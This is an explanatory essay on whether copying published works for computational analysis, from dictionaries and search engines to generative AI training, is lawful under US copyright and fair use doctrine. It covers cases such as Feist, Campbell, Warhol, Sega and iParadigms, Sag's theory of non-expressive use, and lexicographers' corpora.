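# Copying published works for computational analysis: the legal and ethical argument from dictionaries and search engines to generative AI

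## Copying, copyright and the fair use defence

Computational analysis of published works means using a computer to learn about a large body of writing, pictures or sound, such as which pages mention a subject, how often a word occurs or when a phrase came into use. Search engines and scanned libraries work this way, and web archives and dictionaries collect published writing for related reasons. This nearly always requires copying the works first, and copyright gives authors or other rights holders control over copying. Defenders argue that this copying is lawful and fair as long as the copies yield facts about the works and do not put the authors' own words in front of new readers. The same argument is now central to a dispute over generative models, which are AI systems that developers train on existing works to produce new text, images, sound or code. In spring 2026 the copyright lawyer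 Barbara Bruni, in *Training on Trial*, put the number of active American lawsuits over such models at nearly one hundred. Most of the plaintiffs allege that developers trained on their works without permission.

### How a crawler makes copies

Much of the raw material comes from crawlers, programs that automatically fetch and store web pages. A crawler starts with a list of addresses. It requests the page at the first address, and the server sends back a stream of characters in which the main text is mixed with formatting codes, menus and links. The text is now both on the server's disk and in the crawler's working memory. The crawler then writes the page to its own storage, making a complete, durable copy that anyone with access to the disk could read. Another program strips out the formatting and usually saves the bare text as a separate file, which is a second stored copy. The crawler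 adds the page's links to its list of addresses and repeats the process.

The analysis begins only at this point, when a program runs through the bare text and derives something from it, such as a table of word frequencies or an index of the pages on which each word occurs. Whether this product is itself a copy depends on how much of the text it retains. Nobody could rebuild an article from a list of the pages that contain "harbour". But many search indexes also record the position of every word so that users can search for an exact phrase, and sorting such an index by position would reproduce the article without its punctuation and capitals.

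Section 106(1) of the US Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work in copies. Text held only briefly in a computer's memory may not count as a copy, because the Act requires a copy to last for more than a transitory period. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024), Matthew Sag cites fellow law professor Michael Carroll's point that software can do a great deal of statistical analysis on the fly. A crawler that analysed each page on arrival and then discarded it might therefore not infringe the reproduction right. But AI developers usually keep the text so that they can remove duplicates, filter out toxic material and train again later, and Sag has no doubt that these stored copies trigger the right.

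### What a word count contains

Suppose that someone publishes these two sentences:

*The fog sat on the harbour like a wet coat. The harbour master sat and waited.*

A program that ignores capitals and punctuation would turn them into this table.

| Occurrences | Words |
|---|---|
| 3 | the |
| 2 | harbour, sat |
| 1 | a, and, coat, fog, like, master, on, waited, wet |

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, images or arrangement an author chose, and it is hard to find any in the table. The twelve different words belong to the English language, and the numbers are facts about the two sentences. The writer contributed the order of the words, above all the comparison of fog to a wet coat, but the table doesn't preserve that order. The sixteen words can be arranged in about 872 billion ways, and nothing in the table shows which one the writer chose. If the layout, by frequency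 and then alphabetically, is anyone's expression, it is that of whoever made the table.

If the program instead counted every run of three words within a sentence, the answer would be different. The table would include "like a wet" and "a wet coat". These runs overlap, and there are only two ways to join them all into a pair of sentences. One contains "The fog sat on the harbour master sat and waited", which no reader would accept. The other is the original, including its simile. So "statistics about a text" can contain none of the author's expression or nearly all of it.

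To make even the harmless table, the program had to copy both sentences in full, including the simile. Whether anyone was entitled to make that copy falls under a different body of law from the law on facts, which determines who owns the table.

### Why facts are free

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however an author describes it. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained for the Supreme Court why copyright does not protect facts. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published directories covering wider areas, asked for a licence to use the listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were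 identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists.

The Court ruled for Feist. A work earns copyright only if it is original, meaning that its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Facts do not qualify, because the first person to report a fact has discovered it rather than created it, as a census taker discovers the population of a town. A collection of facts can still have a copyright if someone selected or arranged them with a little originality, but the protection is "thin" and covers only the selection and arrangement. Rural had listed every subscriber in alphabetical order, an arrangement O'Connor called "practically inevitable", and the same could fairly be said of the layout of the word-count table. The Court also rejected the older "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had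 protected directories as a reward for the labour of compiling them. O'Connor granted that it may seem unfair for others to use the fruits of that labour without paying, but answered that the main purpose of copyright is to promote the progress of science and the arts, not to reward authors' labour.

Two limits on *Feist* matter for computational analysis. First, Rural's subscribers had their telephone numbers before Rural printed them, whereas nobody could count the word "harbour" in the two sentences above until somebody had written them. It still seems right to treat the count as a discovery, since the writer composed the sentences and not the count, but this extends the ruling. The second limit is more serious. O'Connor wrote that to prove infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. Feist needed no excuse for copying the names,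 towns and numbers in the white pages because they were not original. A crawler copies the expression along with the facts, so its operator needs an excuse.

### The four factors

In the United States that excuse is usually fair use, a defence that judges developed over more than a century and that Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. The section mentions criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify, and it directs courts to consider four factors:

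1. *The purpose and character of the use*, including whether it is commercial. The court examines what the copier was using the work for, and whether the original already serves that purpose.
2. *The nature of the copyrighted work.* Novels and songs lie closer to the core of copyright than directories or news reports, so a copier has more trouble excusing their use.
3. *The amount and substantiality of the portion used.* Importance counts as well as length. In 1985 the Supreme Court held some 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoirs against *The Nation* magazine, because they were "the heart of the book". A year earlier it had excused people who taped whole television programmes at home.
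4. *The effect on the work's market or value.* The court considers what the owner would lose if everybody did what the defendant did, and it includes the market for adaptations and other derivative works.

No factor decides a case alone, and there is no fixed formula. In *Toward a Fair Use Standard*, the judge Pierre Leval (1990) warned against treating the four factors as a score card that gives victory to whoever wins most of them.

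The copyright owner must first prove the two elements of infringement. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the defendant must then prove it, which includes producing evidence about markets. Kevin Madigan, in *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, a Hudson Institute policy memo that argues the copyright owners' side, stresses that AI companies will bear this burden on every factor. That is correct, but a defendant can lose on one factor and still win the case.

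### Transformative use, from Leval to *Warhol*

The term "transformative use" entered the law through Leval's article and does not appear in section 107. Leval wrote the article after an appeals court disagreed with two of his fair use decisions, both about biographers who had quoted their subjects' unpublished writings. He concluded that judges, himself included, had been deciding such cases by intuition. He proposed that the first factor concerns whether the copying is justified, which depends mainly on whether the copier uses the material "in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original". A critic who quotes a novel to show its faults passes this test, but a biographer who quotes dazzling passages because they make good reading does not. Leval admitted that he had been too lenient with a biographer of J. D. Salinger who did this.

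From the start, he held that a transformative purpose does not guarantee that the defence succeeds, since the copier may take more than the purpose justifies or may damage the author's incentive to write. On the fourth factor, he argued that the only harm that counts is the loss that occurs when the copy serves the buyer as a substitute for the original. If a forgone licence fee were enough by itself, the factor would always favour the owner, because fair users by definition have not paid one. He also thought it irrelevant whether the copier acted in good faith, which bears on the later dispute over AI developers who trained on pirated books.

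Four years later the Supreme Court adopted Leval's test in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had been refused permission to parody Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" and released the parody anyway. An appeals court ruled against the group, largely because it presumed that commercial copying is unfair, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter wrote that a court should ask whether the new work merely supersedes the original or adds something new, "with a further purpose or different character", and that the more transformative a work is, the less other factors such as commercialism will matter. He also distinguished parody from satire. A parody has to imitate its target to make its point, but a satire that uses a famous song to mock something else can work without that song, so it must justify the borrowing.

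The Court held that a commercial parody *may* be fair use, but it did not decide whether the group's song was, although the decision is often remembered as a victory for the song and Madigan writes that the Court held it to be fair use. The Court found that the group had copied no more of the lyrics than the parody needed, expressed no opinion on the repeated bass riff, and sent the case back. It did so partly because the group bore the burden of proof and had offered no evidence about the market for an ordinary rap version of the original song. The Court would not grant it judgment without that evidence. On the fourth factor, Souter agreed with Leval that the harm that counts is substitution, so copyright law offers no remedy if a parody is so cruel that nobody wants the original any more.

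In *Campbell*, Souter also described a transformative work as one that alters the original with new expression, meaning or message. Many film adaptations do this, yet section 106(2) reserves adaptations to the copyright owner as derivative works. The legal scholars Balganesh and Menell observe that the Court avoided this conflict. In the following decades, lower courts read the phrase generously. Madigan cites a study by Jiarui Liu in which a finding of transformative use led to a finding of fair use 94 per cent of the time.

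The Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use the photograph once, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made a series of sixteen works from it. In 2016, after Prince's death, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine cover. Condé Nast paid the foundation $10,000 and paid Goldsmith nothing.

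The justices held by seven votes to two that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. The photograph and the silkscreen were both portraits of Prince for magazines to print with stories about him, so their purposes were substantially the same, and the use was commercial. The different meaning conveyed by *Orange Prince* was not enough, because otherwise the defence would override the owner's right to derivative works. When a commercial use shares the original's purpose, the copier needs some other justification, such as the parodist's need to imitate. The ruling covers only the first factor, which was all the foundation had brought before the Court, and a single use, the 2016 licence. The Court gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been free to make the pictures or whether a museum may hang them, because the same copying can be fair for one purpose but not for another.

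A single page stored by a crawler may therefore need several defences. The word-count table has a strong one, since nobody would read it instead of the sentences about the fog, and making it requires processing every word. Training a generative model is harder to classify. Madigan argues that it shares the purpose of the books and songs it draws on, because the model's output competes with them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the US Copyright Office that courts had long recognised "this sort of transformative use" as lawful. Madigan is describing the model's output and Anthropic the copying done to train it, and *Warhol* does not settle which of these uses a court should judge. Condé Nast printed the disputed picture on a cover, and 2 Live Crew sold nearly a quarter of a million recordings, so the justices did not have to decide in either case what purpose a copy serves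 when the public never sees or hears it.

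## Non-expressive use: copying a work without showing it to a reader

According to Sag, a copy that the public never sees or hears usually does no harm that copyright exists to prevent. He first set out this view in *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009), a study of four systems that copy whole works automatically and in bulk: Google's stored copies of web pages, its image search, its scanning of library books, and Turnitin, a service that checks students' essays for plagiarism. He called this kind of copying non-expressive use, meaning copying that does not communicate a work's original expression to any human reader, viewer or listener. The argument for allowing it has three premises and a conclusion:

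1. Copyright protects authors' control over the communication of their original expression to people.
2. A copy that only a machine processes communicates no expression to anyone.
3. The process yields facts about the work and little or none of its protected expression.
4. The copying therefore leaves the author's protected interest intact and should normally be lawful.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Sag defends by showing that copyright law repeatedly focuses on what reaches an audience. Readers may take facts and ideas from a book without asking. To decide whether one song infringes another, courts ask what an ordinary listener would hear. When newspapers put freelance writers' articles into electronic databases, the Supreme Court based its decision in *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (2001) on how the articles appeared to users, not on how the computer stored them.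 Courts also generally refuse to find infringement in a draft that the writer never published. Sag adds, in *Some thoughts on Fair use, Transformative Use and Non-Expressive Use* (2015), that before digital technology courts could reasonably presume that anyone who copied an expressive work wanted its expression.

### Video games and student essays

Courts had excused copying of this kind for 17 years before Sag named it. Accolade, a video game publisher, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without paying Sega for a licence. Game cartridges contain object code, ones and zeros that a console can execute but people can hardly read. Accolade's engineers copied the code of three Sega games, converted it into a readable form, worked out how a game communicates with the console, and then wrote their own games. When Sega released a console with an extra validation check, the engineers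 studied Sega's code again and added a short header to their games to pass the check. A law firm's note, *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering*, puts this header at 20 to 25 bytes in games of 0.5 to 1.5 megabytes, so at most about one byte in 20,000 came from Sega.

A trial judge ruled for Sega, partly because Accolade had copied for profit and to compete. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. The court accepted that the engineers' working copies could infringe even though the finished games did not. But it held that taking a program apart to understand its unprotected elements is fair use if the copier has a legitimate reason and "no other means of access to the unprotected elements exists". Sag's premises do not include that second condition, but a word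 counter would meet it anyway, since nobody can count the words of a book without going through the text.

The same court went a little further in *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. While developing it, the company's engineers repeatedly copied the software built into Sony's console to see how it behaved, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court held that the copying was fair, because fair use "preserves public access to the ideas and functional elements" of programs. It acknowledged that Sony might sell fewer consoles, but regarded this as a result of legitimate competition.

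Neither case fits the definition neatly, because people did read the copies. Accolade's engineers, for example, studied Sega's code closely. Sag has not been entirely consistent about such cases. In 2015 he wrote that the reverse engineering decisions "are not exactly non-expressive use cases", but in 2024 he listed them first among his examples. In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), the law professor James Grimmelmann offers a way to reconcile these positions. The engineers read the code for technical information and did not enjoy the games as a player would, and Accolade's customers never received Sega's expression. This explanation is convincing, but it changes the test. Under it, a copy can pass even if somebody has looked at it, as long as the expression does not reach the work's audience.

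Software poses a further problem because people mostly value a program for what it does. Someone who runs a pirated spreadsheet program could claim that their use is non-expressive. Accepting that claim would defeat Congress's decision to give programs copyright, so Sag treats ordinary use of software as an exception to his principle.

Turnitin, the plagiarism checker, is a closer match. When a student submits an essay, Turnitin computes a digital "fingerprint" of it and compares this with material on the internet, commercial databases of articles and earlier students' papers. The teacher receives a report estimating what percentage of the essay is unoriginal. If the school chooses, Turnitin also keeps the essay to check against future ones. Four high school students sued the owner, iParadigms, for archiving their work. At the time, about 7,000 institutions subscribed, and students submitted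 some 125,000 papers a day. The four students' schools, in Virginia and Arizona, gave a zero to anyone who did not use Turnitin. Three of the students had written on their papers that they objected to archiving, but Turnitin archived the papers anyway, as the schools had requested.

Judge William Traxler, writing for the Fourth Circuit in *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC* (2009), upheld a ruling that the archiving was fair use. The students had argued that it could not be transformative because Turnitin stored each essay whole and unaltered. Traxler called this argument "clearly misguided", since a use can be transformative in its function or purpose even if it adds nothing to the work. He also gave limited weight to the company's profits. Of the three cases, this one supports Sag's argument most strongly, because it allowed a business to copy unpublished work completely and permanently over the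 students' express objection.

### How far the premises hold

The wording of the Copyright Act is the obvious difficulty for the first premise. Section 106(1), which creates the reproduction right, does not mention a reader. The rights of distribution, performance and display in the same section all refer to the public, so Congress knew how to impose that limit but did not apply it to reproduction. Congress has also rejected the idea that copies for machines do not count. In 1908, as Grimmelmann recounts, the Supreme Court held that the perforated rolls used in player pianos were not copies of the music, because even an expert musician could not read them. Congress changed the rule a year later. Under the present Act, an object can be a copy even if people can perceive the work in it only "with the aid of a machine or device".

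Sag accepts that these acts are copying, but replies that his principle concerns which acts of copying the law should excuse. Piano rolls also differ from a table of word counts because people bought the rolls to hear the tunes. The first premise is a weak account of section 106(1), but a better account of the harm that courts look for when they apply fair use.

The second premise is true of a particular use of a file, but a stored file can have several uses. The students suing iParadigms also alleged that Turnitin might send a complete essay to any client who asked for it. They had no evidence that this had happened to their own papers, so the court considered only the archiving. If Turnitin had sent their essays to clients, it would have needed a different defence. Meltwater, a company that monitored news on 162,000 websites, also used its copies in two ways. It sent subscribers excerpts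 from articles and charts analysing the coverage. The Associated Press sued over the excerpts and won in 2013. It did not challenge the charts, although Meltwater had to copy articles to make those too, and the judge described the analysis as "an entirely separate service".

A more serious objection is that a machine may be useful precisely because it captures expression. Turnitin compares the wording of essays, which copyright protects. A student who puts the facts from another essay in new words gives the system little to match, while one who copies the sentences gives it a lot. The Fourth Circuit therefore can't be quite right that Turnitin's use of the essays was "completely unrelated to expressive content". The better defence is that the teacher learns how much of an essay matches without receiving another student's essay to read. Sag concedes that information about a work is valuable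 and may even affect demand for the work, but he argues that it does not satisfy that demand. On this view, authors are entitled to control the delivery of their expression to readers, and other people may profit from knowing what it contains.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the information extracted. A count of single words satisfies it, but a list of three-word runs may not. A fact about a text also differs from a "fact" that its author made up. Dave Hansen, in *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses* (2024), gives the example of *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. Its publisher could say that every answer was a fact about the programme, but a court ruled against the book because it repackaged *Seinfeld* to entertain the programme's viewers. The programme's writers had invented the events in the answers, whereas the number of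 times a character says "the" is a fact about the text that nobody made up.

### Grimmelmann's objection: machines may copy what people may not

Grimmelmann calls the results of these cases "impeccably correct" as a matter of doctrine, but he worries that together they create a two-track law. Courts closely examine copying for human readers and allow copying for "robots", his word for any computer program, with little scrutiny. A scholar can skim a million books by computer "with abandon", while one who wants to read a few closely must pay for them. The law favors the first scholar, even though copyright is supposed to value the human engagement with a book that the second seeks.

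He expects the rule to encourage companies to replace human readers with software and to copy on a larger scale. The rule also protects harmful programs. Spammers use software that recycles text, from Shakespeare to sports stories, to get past email filters, and by the logic of these cases, copying for either the spam programs or the filters is fair use. He also suggests, while acknowledging that he is speculating, that free access to humanity's writing could hasten the arrival of a dangerous superintelligence, and asks which of the four factors includes "existential risk to humanity".

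People can also read a work without infringing copyright, so the two scholars' positions differ less than they seem to. Grimmelmann notes that section 106 does not list reading among the exclusive rights. The second scholar can borrow her books from a library and owes their authors nothing for reading them. Computational analysis needs a legal excuse only because a computer has to copy a text to process it. The law does favour computational analysis over human reading when both involve making copies. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court held that scientists at an oil company had not made fair use of journal articles by photocopying them to keep for later reading. Texaco would have had a much better case if it had copied the same articles to count the chemicals they mentioned. Sag regards this difference as justified. The photocopies substituted for copies that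 the publishers sold, which a list of chemicals would not have done.

A later ruling also weakened one of Grimmelmann's best examples. TVEyes recorded 1,400 television and radio stations around the clock so that customers could search the broadcasts. In 2014 a trial judge found this transformative, partly because no person could watch so much television, and Grimmelmann saw the decision as a sign that scale alone could turn copying into fair use. But in 2018 an appeals court held that, despite the scale of its recording, TVEyes had gone beyond fair use by letting customers watch and share ten-minute clips, which would probably give them all the Fox News material they wanted. Fox did not contest the copying for search on appeal.

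Sag argues that copyright is the wrong place to judge harmful uses. If fair use depended on a technology's overall benefits, he says, a ruling on AI might depend on whether the judge put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent or 0.00001 per cent. Grimmelmann partly agrees, allowing that copyright may be the wrong tool for stopping spam. But he is right that it would be odd to make everything depend on whether the reader is a machine. As he says of Turnitin, if checking for plagiarism is a good enough purpose, it should not matter whether computers or employees compare the essays. This objection counts against the version of Sag's principle in which no human ever reads the copy, but not against the version that emerged from *Sega*, which depends on what reaches the audience, because a clerk who tallied words by hand would pass that test as easily as a program.

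### A reason for finding fair use

If the first premise described the limits of the reproduction right itself, non-expressive copying would not infringe at all and would need no defence. The legal theorist Abraham Drassinower, whom Grimmelmann cites, takes roughly this position. He argues that a defendant who does not communicate the work again need not show that her use was fair, because in the relevant sense she has not used the work at all. Some of Sag's phrases suggest the same view, but in 2009 he proposed that courts apply the principle through fair use rather than create a separate defence. They would treat a non-expressive use like a highly transformative one under the first factor, regard the amount taken as qualitatively insignificant under the third, and find no relevant market harm under the fourth. The courts in *Sega* and *iParadigms* both relied on fair use, although neither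 used Sag's term.

Whether non-expressive use is sufficient for fair use matters in practice, because the defendant has to prove fair use and a court can weigh other facts against it. In 2015 Sag described non-expressive use as sufficient. He was more cautious in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2023), saying that it has profound implications for each factor but "is not conclusive" of the outcome. A court might ask whether the copier had lawful access to the works, or whether it ignored robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages. He also mentioned, without endorsing it, the argument that it is unfair to systematically extract a website's unprotected content and use it to replace the site. The later position is more realistic, because the statute makes no exception for copying by machine.

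Sag also makes an argument that does not depend on what copyright protects. A search index or plagiarism database is of little use unless it covers nearly everything, and asking each owner for permission is extremely expensive. He estimated that clearing the rights to the books Google scanned would have cost between one and ten billion dollars before any payment to authors. He therefore favours cheap ways for owners to opt out, and thinks that providing one should count in a defendant's favour under the first and fourth fair use factors. This argument supports large systems better than small ones, because a researcher who wants to count the words in three novels could write to three publishers for permission.

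### Concepts that are easy to confuse with it

Courts have usually classed these cases as transformative use, but a use can be transformative without being non-expressive, and vice versa. A parody transforms a song, but it is an expressive use because it presents the song's expression to a new audience in altered form. Sag's example of a non-expressive use that isn't transformative is an imagined robot in the subway that scans a poster for a rock concert in Central Park and changes its route to avoid the crowds. The robot copies the poster into its memory but creates nothing and conveys no message. It would be strained to call this transformative in the sense the Supreme Court meant when it wrote about parody, and absurd to call it infringement. In Sag's view, the two kinds of use are connected because neither is likely to replace the author's expression.

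"Non-consumptive" research is often used as a synonym for non-expressive use, including by Hansen, but the term was originally narrower. It appears in a proposed settlement of the authors' lawsuit over Google Books. A court rejected the settlement, which would have allowed computational analysis of the scanned books as long as researchers did not read or display substantial portions to understand their "intellectual content". That restriction covers ideas as well as expression, so it forbids something that copyright allows. The permission would also have covered only research, whereas a commercial spam filter can make non-expressive use of a text.

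Intermediate copying means making copies as a step towards a final product that does not contain the protected material. The term describes the stage at which copying takes place, so it can apply even if someone sees the copies. Dish Network, a satellite television company, sold recorders that could skip advertisements, and made its own copies of Fox programmes to check that the skipping worked. The court held that these test copies were not fair use, although its acceptance of the skipping as fair use would seem to excuse them. Grimmelmann finds the result easier to justify under the idea of non-expressive use, because Dish's employees had watched the programmes.

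The Supreme Court's decision in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021) is related to *Sega* but rests on other grounds. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java programming system for its Android phone software. The lines were declarations, which name the tasks that the system can perform and let programmers call on them. Keeping the familiar names let programmers who knew Java write for Android. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, held that this was fair use. Sag reads the opinion as relying partly on the new creativity that Android would enable, and partly on programmers' existing skills, the need for programs to work together, the industry's habit of reusing such interfaces and the small share of the code that Google took.

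Like Accolade, Google wanted its product to work with something that other people already used. But Accolade discarded nearly all of Sega's code before it sold a game, while Google kept Oracle's declarations in Android, where programmers relied on them. Google v. Oracle is therefore weak support for the claim that copying is harmless if nobody sees the result, though it better supports the idea that copying the functional parts of a program need not replace the program. Breyer also told courts to consider the public benefits of the copying under the fourth factor, which brings in the kind of policy judgment that Sag would mostly keep out.

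### Four tools and one definition

A plagiarism checker's use of an essay is non-expressive when it reports only a percentage of matching text. If it also shows the teacher a matching paragraph from another student's essay, it communicates that paragraph, and the checker's owner must defend the display separately. The defence may well succeed, since the teacher needs to see both passages together to judge whether one student copied the other. But it would be a traditional argument about transformative purpose, like the one a critic makes for quoting a novel.

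A program that dates anonymous texts is an easier case. It might compare an unsigned letter with thousands of dated newspapers and use the letter's spelling and vocabulary to date it to the 1930s. The program's owner had to copy the newspapers, but users never see a sentence from them. The answer is a fact about the letter, inferred from habits of language that were common in the period and that no one journalist owns.

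The third tool measures an author's style, for example by recording the average length of her sentences and how often she writes "upon" instead of "on". These measurements capture how her expression differs from that of other writers. The use is still non-expressive, because a list of averages conveys none of her sentences and copyright does not protect a style as such. It would no longer be non-expressive if the tool also stored her favourite similes.

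Suppose the owner uses the same averages to produce new stories in her manner. The copying and the measurements are identical, and if the stories contain none of her wording, characters or plots, they communicate no protected expression to readers, so the use is still non-expressive by the definition. In his Senate testimony, Sag dismissed claims to copyright in a style as "misconceived", and he extends his argument to generative models if they do not reproduce their training texts. But the tool's owner copied her books to make stories for people who might otherwise buy them, and after *Warhol* a court would take that shared purpose seriously. A convincing imitation might also need a profile so detailed that it preserved some of her phrases, such as the fog that sat "like a wet coat", and the new stories could then show them to readers.

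## Dictionaries: collecting published sentences to describe words

Lexicographers, the people who write dictionaries, were collecting published sentences by hand long before anyone could measure an author's style by computer. No authority decides what most English words mean, so lexicographers have to look at how people use them. They write each definition in their own words and often print a few of the collected sentences below it.

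### Slips and citation files

For his *Dictionary of the English Language* (1755), Samuel Johnson went through books underlining the words he wanted to illustrate in pencil and writing each word's first letter in the margin. His assistants then copied the passages onto slips of paper. The dictionary included about 114,000 of them. Johnson meant to quote no living authors, and although he made exceptions, most of the writers he quoted were dead and could not object. He often cut the passages to save space, and warned in his preface that they should no longer be taken as conveying "the sentiments or doctrine of their authours". This is close to Sag's idea that a copy can serve a purpose other than delivering the author's work to a reader. But Johnson also admitted sparing some passages because they would scatter "verdure and flowers" among the dry matter of philology, so he kept those for readers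 to enjoy rather than to show what a word meant.

The *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED) expanded the method by using volunteers. James Murray, its editor from 1879, asked the public to read books and send in slips, each with a word, a sentence containing it, and the author, title, date and page. Volunteers sent about five million slips, and the first edition, completed in 1928, printed some 1.8 million quotations. Murray had asked readers to look out for words that struck them as rare, new or peculiar, and as a result they sent too few examples of common words. He found about fifty slips for the obsolete word "abusion" and fewer than five for "abuse". The slips could show that somebody had used a word in a given year, but not how common the word was.

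Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, has kept a similar file since the 1880s. Its editors spend part of the working day reading newspapers, magazines and books. They mark unfamiliar words and new uses of familiar ones, along with enough context to show the meaning. The file now holds more than 15 million of these citations. An editor revising an entry sorts the word's citations into groups by meaning, compares the groups with the existing definition, and changes the definition if it no longer covers them.

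### Corpora, and who asked permission

Computers let researchers count ordinary words as well as notice unusual ones. In the early 1960s, Henry Kučera and W. Nelson Francis of Brown University assembled a corpus, a body of texts for analysis, from 500 samples of American publications from 1961, each about 2,000 words long. The manual for the Brown Corpus credits newspapers and other rights holders for permission to use their material.

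In 1980, the publisher Collins and the University of Birmingham began COBUILD, a project that built a corpus specifically for writing a dictionary. In its later dictionaries, Collins thanks the many hundreds of people and companies who gave permission for copyright material to go into that corpus's successor, the Bank of English. The British National Corpus, which a group led by Oxford University Press completed in 1994, has 100 million words and includes at most about 45,000 words from any one book. Its compilers asked rights holders to agree to a standard licence that lets users study the texts and publish their findings but not republish the texts. They could not obtain worldwide rights to every text, so they removed nearly fifty before releasing the corpus outside Europe.

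Mark Davies, a linguist at Brigham Young University, took a different approach with the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which has over a billion words. He relied on fair use. People who search the corpus online see a word with a little of its context, and in the version that researchers can download, ten words are missing from every 200. The gaps hardly affect a study of word frequencies, but they make the texts unpleasant to read. (Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts the frequency of words in scanned books, displays no passages at all.)

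So compilers follow no single custom. The publishers who asked for permission may have thought the law required it, or may only have wanted to avoid a dispute. A court would probably not count the request against them in either case, since the Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that asking for a licence does not weigh against a later claim of fair use.

### How "set in" got its definition

The phrasal verb "set in" shows what a lexicographer can learn from a corpus. John Sinclair, who led COBUILD, examined it in a concordance, which lists every occurrence of a word in the middle of its own line, with a few words on either side. A lexicographer must first discard the lines in which the two words are adjacent but don't form the phrasal verb, such as "a novel set in Wales". In the remaining lines something begins, so "begin" might seem an adequate definition.

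Sinclair then looked at the subjects of "set in", which included rot, decay, malaise, despair, infection, prejudice, disillusion and rigor mortis. A few were neutral and some concerned the weather, but hardly any were welcome. The COBUILD dictionary therefore explains the verb like this: "If something unpleasant sets in, it begins and seems likely to continue or develop."

The discovery that the subjects of "set in" tend to be unpleasant does not come from any one sentence. The writer who reported that rot had set in was not making a claim about English grammar, and could not have known that hundreds of strangers were choosing similar subjects. Finding this pattern is about as far as analysis can get from taking an author's expression. It is also more clearly a discovery than counting the words in one text, because no single author created the pattern.

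### Three acts with different legal grounds

Gathering sentences is copying, even when a volunteer does it by hand. But a single sentence is usually a trivial part of a book, and American courts do not treat trivial copying as infringement. If a sentence is distinctive enough that copying it is not trivial, a lexicographer still has a strong fair use argument, since she needs only a little of the work and uses it as evidence about a word. Copying 45,000 words of a novel into a corpus is not trivial. A compiler who does this without permission needs the kind of argument that succeeded in *Sega* and *iParadigms*, where the defendants had copied whole works.

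Lexicographers need no legal justification for inferring a word's meaning or frequency from published sentences, because nobody owns facts about usage, just as nobody owns the telephone numbers in *Feist*. Copyright can protect the wording of a definition because the lexicographer chose it, though the protection may be weak when there are only a few sensible ways to explain a word. A rival still can't reprint a whole dictionary on the ground that meanings are facts.

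The third act, printing quotations, is an expressive use, because the OED's readers see the novelist's sentence exactly as she wrote it. The traditional case for quotation justifies it: the sentence is short, it illustrates a point about a word, and nobody would read the dictionary in place of the novel. This argument weakens as the quotation becomes a larger share of its source, so quoting a line from a four-line poem is harder to defend than quoting a line from a long novel.

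No court appears to have ruled on whether lexicographers may collect sentences without permission, so the comparison between dictionaries and AI training is an analogy, not a precedent. The long absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that the practice was legal, because an author had little reason to sue over one copied sentence. For most of the history of dictionaries, lexicographers copied extracts, whereas AI developers copy complete works. Modern dictionary corpora are therefore a closer comparison than Murray's slips. Lexicographers also used the sentences to make dictionaries, which do not compete with novels.

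### Reference books about fiction

Two publishers of reference books about fictional worlds lost court cases that show a limit on the freedom to extract facts. *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, the quiz book that Hansen uses as an example, had 643 questions drawn from 84 of the 86 *Seinfeld* episodes broadcast by then. One question was which sweet a character eats while watching an operation. Only 41 of the questions or answers contained dialogue from the programme, so most of the book copied no sentences from the scripts.

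In *Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing Group* (1998), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, nevertheless held that the book infringed, because the scriptwriters had invented its "facts" and it entertained the programme's own fans. The quiz had not reduced *Seinfeld*'s audience, and the producers had shown hardly any interest in publishing quiz books. But the court considered such books a derivative market that the producers were entitled to keep others out of, even if they chose not to enter it themselves.

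Ten years later, a fan's encyclopedia fared better in principle but still lost in court. Steven Vander Ark, a former school librarian, ran a website called the *Harry Potter Lexicon*, which J. K. Rowling had praised and admitted to consulting. When the small publisher RDR Books prepared to sell a printed version with 2,437 alphabetical entries on the novels' characters, creatures, spells and places, Rowling and Warner Bros. sued to stop it.

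Judge Robert Patterson accepted much of the publisher's case in *Warner Bros. Entertainment v. RDR Books* (2008). He held that helping readers look things up was a transformative purpose and that Rowling had no right to control the whole market for guides to her novels. But he ruled against the Lexicon because many entries copied or closely paraphrased her descriptions, often without quotation marks and at greater length than a reference book needed. The Lexicon also took heavily from two short companion books that Rowling had written as if they were reference works from Harry's world. Because those books were already guides, copying them was much less transformative and could reduce their sales. Patterson blocked publication and awarded $6,750, the minimum of $750 for each of nine books. RDR published a revised guide with more commentary the following year.

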